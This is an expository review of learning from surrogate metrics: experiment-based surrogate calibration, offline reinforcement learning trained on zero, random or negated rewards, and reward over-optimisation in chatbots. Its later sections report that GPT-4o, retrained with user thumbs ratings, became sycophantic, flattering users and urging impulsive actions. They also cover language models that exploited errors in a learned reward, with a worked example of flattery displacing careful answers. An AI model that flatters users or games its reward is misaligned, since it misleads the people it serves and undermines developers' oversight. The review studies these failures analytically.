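Many participants in the earlier workshop had found that quality and predicted engagement tend to be negatively correlated. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this is hard to judge from the items users see. A feed that ranks by both will show an item with low predicted engagement only if its quality is high, so the two can be negatively correlated among displayed items even if they are unrelated across all items.

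### Learning a surrogate from past experiments

A surrogate index is usually estimated from the records of individual users, where people with more free time are more active both early and late. Platforms with many finished experiments can instead treat each experiment as one data point and fit a line relating its effect on the target to its effect on the surrogate. The slope converts a new experiment's surrogate effect into a predicted target effect. Free time doesn't distort the true effects, because random assignment balances it between each experiment's groups.

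According to Bibaut and colleagues, the slope gives the whole effect on the target if changes affect the target only through the surrogate and do so linearly. If changes also have direct effects on the target, unrelated to how much they move the surrogate, the slope gives only the part of the effect that passes through the surrogate.

The difficulty is that the company sees estimated effects, not true ones. Let $\Lambda$ hold the variances and covariances of the true effects across experiments, and $\Omega$ those of the two outcomes across users. With $n$ users in each group, surrogate $s$ and target $r$, the fitted slope approaches

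$$\frac{\Lambda_{sr}+2\,\Omega_{sr}/n}{\Lambda_{ss}+2\,\Omega_{ss}/n}$$

In a made-up clickbait example with arbitrary units, the true effects on clicks have a variance of 10 and a covariance of −2 with the true effects on purchases, so the true slope is −0.2. But users who click more also tend to buy more, so with 100,000 users per group, noise adds 10 to the covariance as well as 20 to the variance.

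| Users per group | Variance of click effects | Covariance with purchase effects | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | 8 | +0.27 |
| 1 million | 12 | −1 | −0.08 |
| 10 million | 10.2 | −1.9 | −0.19 |
| True effects | 10 | −2 | −0.20 |

With the smallest experiments, the company would conclude that changes which attract more clicks also increase purchases. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* that running more experiments of the same size doesn't remove this bias, which is worse when most of the experiments barely affect the outcomes.

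Placebo experiments show the problem. The analyst takes real experiments and randomly reshuffles which users count as treated, so no true effects remain. The estimated effects on the two outcomes are still correlated, because a group that happens to contain more active users scores higher on both. In the made-up case, the placebo slope is $10/20=0.5$, the same as the slope across users. Larger placebo experiments bring the estimated effects closer to zero but don't change the slope.

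At Netflix, Bibaut and colleagues took 96 comparisons between a changed version and the existing one, and reduced them to different numbers of users. The slope between a short-term and a long-term outcome was about 50% larger with one million users per experiment than with 15 million.

### Subtracting the error or splitting the users

Bibaut and colleagues propose estimating the noise and subtracting it. In the smallest made-up experiments, the covariance becomes $8-10=-2$ and the variance $30-20=10$, which gives the correct slope of −0.2. If the noise is the same in every experiment, it is easy to estimate because the company can estimate it from its entire user base. In the Netflix data, the correction reduced the median error in the covariance by about 63%. Their benchmark was the corrected estimate from the full-size experiments, which probably favours the correction somewhat.

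Experiment splitting, which Provenzano used at Zalando, corrects for noise without estimating it. It takes the surrogate effect from one half of the users and the target effect from the other, so the covariance between the two effects is right on average. An ordinary regression on these effects would still give too shallow a slope, because noise inflates the variance of the surrogate effects. In the made-up example, with halves of 50,000 users per group, the slope would be $-2/(10+40)=-0.04$. Replacing the inflated variance with the covariance between the surrogate effects in the two halves, which is 10 on average, restores the slope to −0.2.

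Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, separate true effects from noise with a statistical model of 307 tests of a recommendation system. They judge a surrogate by the correlation between its estimated effect and the true effect on the target:

$$\text{quality}=\frac{\text{correlation of the true effects}}{\sqrt{1+\text{noise variance}/\text{variance of true surrogate effects}}}$$

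Noise shrinks as experiments grow, so the best surrogate depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose surrogate A has a true correlation of 0.9 and a noise ratio of 9, while surrogate B has a true correlation of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.2. B is better, with a quality of 0.46 against A's 0.28. In experiments 30 times as large, A is better, with a quality of 0.79 against B's 0.50.

On held-out tests, the weighted combination of three surrogates had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier combination and 0.26 for the best single surrogate. The improvement is modest, and all three values are low. Under the paper's model, a quality of 0.30 means that the surrogate gets the direction of the target effect right in about 60% of tests, although many of its mistakes would be on changes that have little effect.

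Removing shared error can also make it harder to choose between surrogates. In Provenzano's example, surrogate A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the target, and surrogate B has one of 0.8. Shared error adds 1.0 to the estimated covariance for A and 0.4 to the estimate for B. Subtracting it shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves the noise that comes from having few experiments. If the standard error of the gap is 0.4, the analyst picks the wrong surrogate 2% of the time without the correction and 31% with it.

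Uncorrected slopes or correlations are a natural starting point for ranking surrogates. In simulations based on Zalando's archive, the uncorrected correlation put 82% of pairs in the right order, compared with 73% for the slope that Bibaut and colleagues recommend. It did better because Zalando's better surrogates also tend to have more shared error. When Provenzano set the shared error in the simulation to zero, accuracy without the correction fell to 60%. With clickbait, shared error pushes the ranking in the wrong direction, so the correction is essential. A company can use experiment splitting to find out which situation it is in.

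### Accurate estimates or good launches

Many of the experts doubted that a surrogate learned from individual users could ever give unbiased estimates. But participants from two organisations reported that launch decisions based on such surrogates were highly consistent with decisions based on the long-term outcome. If a company only has to decide whether to launch, and launching costs nothing, it needs to know only the sign of the effect, as was the case for *The Boston Globe*'s discounts.

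Other decisions depend on the size of the effect. A company may have to weigh a gain in visits against lost revenue or the cost of running a larger model. Sigerson and colleagues add that trust suffers when a precise estimate later proves wrong, and that most checks of launch decisions have too little statistical power to reveal a misaligned surrogate. The experts also preferred simple surrogates because managers want to know why the number moved. They found it hard to improve on an autosurrogate, though mostly when they judged surrogates by whether decisions agreed, which is an easier test than accuracy.

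Even a company that cares only about launches needs a sound estimate of how well its launch rule works. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) estimates this by adding up the target gains that a rule would have produced across past tests. The estimate is too high if the gains are measured on the same users whose data determined the launches. Suppose 100 changes have no effect, and the company launches those that seem to raise the surrogate. If the surrogate and target have a correlation of 0.5 across users, the launched changes will appear to raise the target by an average of 0.4 standard errors.

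Chou and colleagues therefore apply the rule to some of the users in each test and measure the gain on the rest. From 123 Netflix tests, they estimated that a new rule would increase the total gain by 33%, and Netflix adopted it. At Zalando, using the same customers for both steps more than doubled the apparent reward from choosing surrogates without a correction, from 0.249 to 0.562.

Sometimes the target is available at the end of the test but too noisy to rely on alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, then bases the launch on a weighted average of the estimated effects on surrogate and target. If $z$ is the threshold for statistical significance and $\Lambda_r$ is the column of $\Lambda$ that belongs to the target, the best weights are approximately proportional to

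$$\Big(\Lambda+(1+z^2)\,\frac{2\,\Omega}{n}\Big)^{-1}\Lambda_r$$

In a very large experiment, the noise term vanishes and all the weight goes to the target. In smaller experiments, more weight goes to the surrogate, especially if the true effects on it closely follow the true effects on the target.

Using the surrogate alone becomes riskier in one respect as experiments grow, because larger experiments are better at detecting movements in the surrogate that don't matter for the target. In Chou's main simulation, the true effects on the surrogate and the target have a correlation of 0.8. Those settings imply that a surrogate-only rule launches 28% of the changes that do nothing for the target when each group has 1,000 users, and 45% when each has 20,000.

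Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests in which clicks were the surrogate for plays. With 5 million users per group, clicks got 52% of the weight, and with 25 million they got only about 10%. These weights depend on the units of the two outcomes, so they don't measure how much each one influences the decision. Below 2 million users per group, the blend consisted entirely of clicks, and above that it had a higher expected return than either outcome alone. But the expected returns come from the same fitted model as the weights, and relying on one outcome is a special case of blending, so the blend could not have done worse than either one. Clicks alone also did better than plays alone at every size, which is good evidence that a sensitive surrogate can be worth more than a noisy target.

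### Pooling experiments without surrogacy

The surrogate index assumes that an early gain caused by a treatment lasts as long as an early difference between users. Suppose that users who order 10 more meals than average one month tend to order 9 more than average the next, because some people like takeaways more than others. A promotion adds 10 orders per user in the first month but only 3 in the next. An index learned from individual users predicts a second-month gain of 9, while a regression of late effects on early effects, fitted to past promotions, can predict the actual gain of 3.

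*Many Hands Make Light Work* applies this idea to 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, predicting the effect on day 55 from the effects on days 6 to 19. For each new experiment, the method fits the regression only to past experiments whose early effects followed a similar course. Effects and ordinary outcomes followed different trends over time ($p=0.00002$), which counts against surrogacy and comparability taken together. In about 77% of roughly 1,000 tests, the relation between early and late effects differed significantly between similar experiments and the rest, which supports fitting only to the similar ones.

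To imitate real use, the researchers trained their method on older experiments and predicted the next 50. It was more accurate than two versions of the surrogate index that use group averages. They had no individual records, so they could not compare it with the original surrogate index. Their theory assumes experiments so large that noise is negligible. In smaller ones, the estimated early and late effects would share measurement error. Because the researchers scored the predictions against estimated late effects, that shared error could make the method look more accurate than it is.

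### Why past success may not carry over

All these methods assume that the next experiment resembles the earlier ones, but companies do not choose at random which experiments run for a long time. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually stop an ordinary test early if its effect is very large in either direction, and reserve dedicated long-term tests for the most important changes. Tests of clearly harmful changes end soonest, so companies have little evidence on whether a surrogate that predicts gains well also predicts losses.

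How well a surrogate works also depends on the kind of change being tested. A surrogate learned from experiments with notifications could badly mispredict the effect of a new ranking algorithm, because the two may bring users back for different reasons. Some experts thought that a broad surrogate could serve several kinds of change. Sigerson and colleagues suggest reconciling these views by grouping experiments according to how the changes work, which seems more reliable than grouping them by product team. The matching at DoorDash does something similar automatically, but it uses only the early effects, and two changes can have similar early effects for different reasons.

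A surrogate can also stop working because people start to aim for it. In one expert's example, a company finds that engagement on day 7 correlated with engagement on day 60 in past experiments. A team then sends users a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 rises, but users have no new reason to return on day 60. The correlation held for the changes tested in the past experiments, but none of those changes was designed to raise engagement on day 7 specifically.

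This also limits how far the Netflix result generalizes. The 95% agreement describes the changes that teams proposed at the time, and a new launch rule gives them a reason to propose different ones. The experts thought that even a few long experiments were often worth running to check a surrogate. Running some of them on a random sample of the changes the surrogate recommends would show whether it still works once teams propose changes because of it.

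## Offline reinforcement learning with wrong rewards

A surrogate that ranks actions backwards normally leads to bad choices, but Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found an exception in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots on recorded movements after replacing every reward with zero, a random number or its negative, and many of the robots still moved well. Cautious algorithms and favourable data together produced these results, so they were not evidence that the rewards were aligned.

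### Sequential decisions and pessimism

Reinforcement learning deals with decisions in which each action affects the situations that follow. A robot that leans too far forward now may fall a second later. The context $x$ now goes by the name of state, and the value of an action includes later rewards:

$$Q(x,a)=r(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]$$

Here $x'$ is the next state, $V(x')$ is the value of acting as well as possible from there, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

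An offline algorithm has to estimate these values from a log. Its estimates are least reliable for actions that the log rarely contains, and an algorithm that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick actions it has overrated. It can't try them out to discover the mistake. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty $\Gamma(x,a)$ that grows with the uncertainty, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains:

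$$\hat Q(x,a)=\hat r(x,a)+\gamma\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\hat V(x')]-\Gamma(x,a)$$

In one common version, the penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of times the log contains that action in that state, so an action recorded once gets ten times the penalty of an action recorded 100 times. Other algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or rule out rare actions.

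Pessimism also reduces the amount of data needed. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), guarantees for algorithms without pessimism require data that cover every candidate policy. A pessimistic algorithm can compete with any single policy that the data cover well.

### Zero, random and negated rewards

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) reported that on many standard datasets, replacing all rewards with zeros or a constant worked about as well as using the true rewards, or better. Li and colleagues later tested this on a much larger scale, with about 16,000 training runs and five algorithms, and offered an explanation.

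Their main tests used three simulated bodies from D4RL, a public collection of datasets: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a halfcheetah. The true reward is mostly for moving forward. Runs end early if the hopper or walker falls, but the halfcheetah's runs always last 1,000 steps. The table gives results for ATAC, one of the most pessimistic algorithms, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The "medium" datasets come from a half-trained policy, and the "replay" datasets come from many different policies.

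| Data | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 64.8 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Hopper, replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 82.7 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
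| Halfcheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium hopper data, agents trained with any of the three wrong rewards did better than those trained with the true one, and about twice as well as the recorded behaviour. They also stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recordings.

The result depends on the algorithm. CQL, another popular method, scored 81.4 on the medium walker data with the true reward but only 2.0 with zero rewards. Halfcheetah is an exception for most algorithms, since training with wrong rewards usually did no better than copying the recordings.

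A policy can also stay upright without doing the task. On the hopper's replay data, the PSPI algorithm with negated rewards lasted all 1,000 steps in every run but scored only 31.0, roughly what a hopper earns on this scale for standing still.

Two features of the experiment make the wrong rewards look better than they would in practice. Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, and chose the setting with the best true score. An analyst without true rewards couldn't do that. They also edited the data with wrong rewards, deleting the moments when the hopper or walker fell so that the algorithm would treat falling as outside the data, which gives it information about the task. On hopper data from random behaviour, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 30.5 with the negated one. Deleting the falls raised the true-reward score to 18.8,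 so the deletion accounts for about half of the gap.

They found similar results on 15 tasks with a simulated robot arm. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the negated one, compared with 58% for copying the recordings. Here too the data contained a hint, because the researchers marked each success as a final state in which the robot could stay forever. They note that without such markers, these data would generally not favour good behaviour.

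### How missing data can act as a penalty

Suppose a delivery robot drives along a path. Each minute it can go straight on or turn left onto a verge, from which it always slides into a ditch and stays there. The true reward is −1 for every minute in the ditch and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma=0.9$, being in the ditch is worth $-1/(1-0.9)=-10$, and turning left is worth $0.9\cdot0.9\cdot(-10)=-8.1$.

The engineers stop recording whenever the robot reaches the ditch. A pessimistic algorithm gives the unrecorded ditch the lowest possible value, which is also −10 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the missing data have the same effect as the true penalty. In a second log, the recorder keeps running in the ditch, and a misaligned surrogate gives a reward of 0.5 for each left turn. We assume that this log contains enough examples of every recorded action to make the algorithm's pessimism penalty on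 those actions negligible.

| Reward and log | Value of going straight | Value of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward, recording stops at the ditch | 0 | −8.1 |
| Surrogate, recording stops at the ditch | 0 | −7.6 |
| Zero reward, recording continues | 0 | 0 |
| Surrogate, recording continues | 0.45 | 0.5 |

With the shorter log, the robot stays on the path even though the surrogate favours turning left. With the longer log, the zero rewards do not penalise entering the ditch, and the robot follows the surrogate there immediately. The extra data would do no harm with the true reward, which gives −8.1 for turning left with either log.

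Copying the log is less safe than pessimism here. If the recorded robot turned left in 10% of minutes, a policy that copies it has a 65% chance of leaving the path within ten minutes. The log includes left turns, so only an algorithm that looks ahead will detect that the data end soon after them.

Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. Their theorem describes it as a constrained problem. Let $c(x,a)$ be 1 if the data never contain action $a$ in state $x$, and 0 otherwise. Write $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ for the policy's value under the wrong reward $\tilde r$ and $V_c(\pi)$ for its discounted number of unrecorded steps. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm with enough data approximately solves

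$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)=0$$

even though nobody gave it the constraint. The proof uses the fact that such an algorithm does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every reward function that matches the log on recorded actions, whatever it assigns to the rest. One of those functions gives a huge penalty for every unrecorded action. A policy that often left the data would do terribly under that function, so the algorithm can't have chosen one.

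The theorem also requires the data to cover everything the best policy would do and to ensure that every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem loses at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ of true value. The learned policy then loses at most about $\varepsilon$. The second condition resembles sign preservation, but the wrong reward has to lead to good choices only among policies that stay within the data.

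Data from an optimal policy meet the condition for any reward, because staying within such data means acting optimally. Data also meet it if every surviving policy is good, for instance because a supervisor stopped each run before it went badly wrong. Long recordings then tend to be good, as in most of the hopper and walker data. Length doesn't help identify good recordings when they are all equally long, as in the halfcheetah data.

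The same mechanism can also produce behaviour the analyst doesn't want. Suppose a hospital's records end when a patient recovers and goes home. Unless the analyst marks discharge as a good ending, a pessimistic algorithm may learn to choose treatments that keep patients in hospital. Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward may not fix the wrong behaviour if the data favour it, and that relabelling can't easily remove social biases from a policy learned this way.

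### Broader data and wrong rewards

Broad data give an algorithm more policies to choose from, which helps when the reward is true but can hurt when it is wrong. On the hopper task, replay data led to a higher score than medium data with the true reward (101.5 against 84.8), but a much lower one with the negated reward (48.1 against 91.5). The replay recordings are also worse on average, so variety isn't the only difference between the datasets.

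The datasets that combine medium and expert recordings allow a cleaner comparison. Adding the expert recordings raised ATAC's scores by 19 to 40 points with the true reward, but changed them by about one point or less on all three bodies with the negated reward. The data contained the good behaviour, but the negated reward did not favour it.

This limits how much pessimism can protect the systems in the earlier sections. Thumbtack sent every message to many users at random, as importance weighting requires, so no message was rare enough in the data to incur a large penalty. A pessimistic bandit trained on the same-day signal would still have favoured the wrong messages. A contextual bandit also has no later states, so it can't learn to avoid actions after which the record ends.

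An engineer can instead narrow the data on purpose. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from the logs of 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks, then used the ordinary reward to train on the remaining data. ATAC trained this way stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised safety algorithm for each task, trained on the full data. But deleting unsafe steps does not guarantee safety. On the four tasks that involved circling, ATAC's safety costs were about three to six times the limit.

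### Labelling missing rewards as zero

A related practice uses wrong rewards deliberately. Robotics researchers often have a few recordings with rewards and many without. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, simply gave every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, zero, and trained on everything. They tested this on the hopper with 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones:

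| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Missing rewards set to zero | All true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

With expert recordings, the false zeros did little damage, presumably because a cautious algorithm stays close to good behaviour however that behaviour is labelled. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, the zeros reduced the score from 28.7 to 9.9, although the same recordings would have helped if they had carried their true rewards. The zeros didn't cause the decline in the second row, because true rewards led to the same decline.

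The bias depends on how the labels are distributed. If a share $f$ of the rows for each action in each state has a label, filling in zeros changes an average reward of $r$ to $f\cdot r$. When $f$ is the same everywhere, all rewards shrink by the same factor and the ranking of policies stays the same, although the pessimism penalty becomes larger relative to the rewards. When $f$ varies, the ranking can change. Suppose one action has an average reward of 0.8 and labels on 5% of its rows, and another has an average of 0.3 and labels on 20%. The averages become 0.04 and 0.06, so the worse action looks better.

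The bias is also easier to tolerate in long tasks with plenty of unlabelled data. In Yu and colleagues' bound, the error from having too little data grows with the square of the task's length, but the bias from false zeros grows only in proportion to the length. In a simulated maze, adding zero-labelled recordings raised the score from 17.2 to 82.7, while predicting the missing rewards with a model gave 0.0. A model sometimes predicts rewards that are too high, and training steers the policy toward those errors, whereas a label of zero can never be too high.

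Unlabelled recordings help by showing which state each action leads to, but they can't reduce uncertainty about the reward itself, as *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. Actions in a contextual bandit don't affect later states, so zero-labelling achieves nothing there. If every row has the same chance of a rating, filling in zeros multiplies the ratings-only gradient from the first section by that chance and leaves its relative noise unchanged.

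### Work since 2023

Researchers now use wrong rewards to check their datasets. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, argue that a dataset on which a trivial reward works well is a poor test of learned rewards. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore trains agents on zero, random and negated rewards before using a dataset. An analyst could check a surrogate the same way, by training a second policy on zero rewards. If that policy does as well on the target reward as the one trained on the surrogate, the surrogate's apparent success may be due entirely to the data.

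The scheduling study *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) fits the earlier findings about broad data. Logs of random schedules were more useful than narrower logs, but this advantage shrank or reversed when the reward didn't match the objective or the recordings were incomplete. Staying near the data can also fail to protect against a flawed reward. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) report that language models trained to write summaries exploited errors in a learned reward despite a penalty for moving away from the data. They made the reward model pessimistic instead, and got good summaries without that penalty.

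Other recent work studies which missing rewards are most useful to label. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) considers logs with no rewards, and *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* adds a cautious reward model fitted to the labels. Under the second paper's assumptions, the learned policy's shortfall is at most the sum of two terms. One depends on how well the log covers states and actions, and more labels cannot reduce it. The other depends on uncertainty about rewards in the states the best policy would visit. The method therefore selects labels in states where the reward is uncertain and from which the agent can reach states that currently look valuable. In the paper's tests, training with a few labels chosen this way came close to the results of training with every reward.

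## User ratings as an added reward for ChatGPT

The simulated robots learned from fixed recordings, and staying close to those recordings could protect them from a wrong reward. Developers usually train chatbots by having the model write new answers and using a reward to score each one. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was so sycophantic, or eager to please, that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

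### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI rolled out the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

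Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user results, and later called that the wrong decision.

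OpenAI's user tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the user test had the same weakness as the new reward. If training had taught the model to earn ratings by flattery, the flattery would look like an improvement in a test that counts ratings. The *Globe* study had a similar problem because it used the same index to choose a policy and to estimate its value.

OpenAI is much less certain about the cause. The update combined several changes, including the new reward, fresher data, and changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem together. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thinks the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory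 increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI published no reward weights and no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update. It also did not report training the same model without the ratings, which would show how much they mattered. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That account treats thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, while the later one lists them as an additional reward in this update. OpenAI may have used the ratings differently before, but neither account explains this.

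### Old ratings for new answers

Users rated answers written by earlier versions of the model. The answers written during training have no ratings, so training needs a way to predict them. OpenAI doesn't describe how it did this, but the usual method is to fit a reward model to the rated answers.

This kind of training is only partly offline. The current policy writes the answers, so the developer doesn't need importance weights to correct for a different logging policy. But no user reacts to the new answers, so the log remains the only evidence of what users like, even as the answers become less and less like the ones users rated.

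A surrogate can correlate well with the target reward across logged answers and lose that correlation as the policy changes. Suppose people ask a chatbot about their business plans, and the old model gives three kinds of answer:

| | Share of old answers | Chance of a thumbs-up | Chance that the advice helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Muddled | 38% | 30% | 20% |
| Flattering | 2% | 90% | 10% |

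Across the old answers, the chance of a thumbs-up has a correlation of 0.89 with the chance of helping. Most of the variation is between careful and muddled answers, and flattering ones are too rare to affect the correlation much.

Developers usually keep the new policy near the old one by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the importance weight over the new policy's answers. With starting policy $\pi_0$ and surrogate $s$, the best policy under this penalty is

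$$\pi(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{s/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further:

| | Careful | Muddled | Flattering | Thumbs-up | Advice helps | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 38% | 2% | 55% | 56% | +0.89 |
| $\beta=0.2$ | 85% | 7% | 8% | 69% | 70% | +0.19 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 79% | 1% | 20% | 74% | 66% | −0.80 |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 35% | 0% | 65% | 83% | 35% | −1.00 |

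At first, training mostly replaces muddled answers with careful ones, which helps users. Once the muddled answers are gone, only flattery can raise ratings further. This can happen even if the reward model predicts ratings accurately, because these users give flattering answers the most thumbs-ups.

### A limit on the loss

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove how much a policy can rely on such a correlation. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between surrogate and target across the old policy's answers. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gains in surrogate and target, each measured in standard deviations across those answers. The distance between the policies is the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, the average squared importance weight over the old answers minus one. Then

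$$g_r\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(g_s-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

To prove the bound, let $z_s$ and $z_r$ be the two rewards rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the old policy. The difference $z_s-\rho z_r$ then has variance $1-\rho^2$. Moving to the new policy changes the average of this difference by $g_s-\rho g_r$, which equals the old policy's average of $(w-1)(z_s-\rho z_r)$, where $w$ is the importance weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}\cdot\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and rearranging gives the bound.

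With a correlation of 0.6 and a distance of 0.25, the square root is $\sqrt{0.64\cdot0.25}=0.4$. A surrogate gain of 0.5 therefore guarantees a target gain of at least $(0.5-0.4)/0.6\approx0.17$. With a surrogate gain of 0.3, the lower bound is $-0.17$, so the target may have fallen.

The bound is somewhat cautious. Splitting the target into a part that follows the surrogate and an unrelated part gives a sharper limit, $\rho g_s-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(\chi^2-g_s^2)}$. At a surrogate gain of 0.5, the largest possible at that distance, this limit is 0.30, and at a gain of 0.3 it is −0.14. Both limits are zero at a gain of 0.4, so the simpler one correctly gives the point below which a loss is possible. For the business plans at $\beta=0.05$, it allows a loss of 0.74 standard deviations, close to the actual loss of 0.71.

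The bound soon stops guaranteeing a gain as the developer optimises the surrogate harder. One simple method is best-of-$n$ selection, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The distance is then $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.6, the best of four answers has a guaranteed target gain of 0.20. For the best of eight, the surrogate gain is 1.42 but the square-root term is 1.45, so the bound no longer rules out a loss.

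Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training rule, which is to maximise the surrogate minus $\sigma_s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\cdot\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma_s$ is the surrogate's standard deviation. The rule keeps the policy closer to its starting point when the correlation $\rho$ is weak. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this rule. To apply it exactly, a developer must know $\rho$, which requires target rewards for some of the old answers. The bound also doesn't cover answers that the old policy never gives.

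### The early over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall shown in the made-up chatbot example. Collecting human ratings at every step was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

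With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and constants $\alpha$ and $\eta$ that depend on the reward model and the method, the gold gain followed

$$d\,(\alpha-\eta\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d\,(\alpha-\eta\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\eta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed it up to 60,000.

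Larger reward models and more labels raised gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL distance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

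These curves reflect only errors in predicting the ratings. If the ratings favour flattery, as OpenAI suspects, even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would train the policy to flatter.

Training on a fixed set of preferences doesn't avoid the problem. Direct preference optimisation and similar methods take pairs of answers and make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They are purely offline because they need no separate reward model and no new answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used these methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, and GPT-4 judged the results. Quality again rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. When the penalty for moving away was weak, quality peaked after only about a quarter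 of the data. How well a model predicted the preferences was only weakly related to how good its summaries were.

Rafailov and colleagues trace this to answers missing from the data. If the possible answers are A, B and C, and one rater prefers A to B while another prefers B to A, the method makes A and B equally likely. Giving each a probability of 50% fits the data perfectly, but so does giving each 1% and leaving 98% for C, which nobody rated. Pessimism would penalise C, but in these methods only the link to the starting policy limits C's probability.

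### Heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, and about 0.1% of answers get one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, varying only the weight on this reward and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed.

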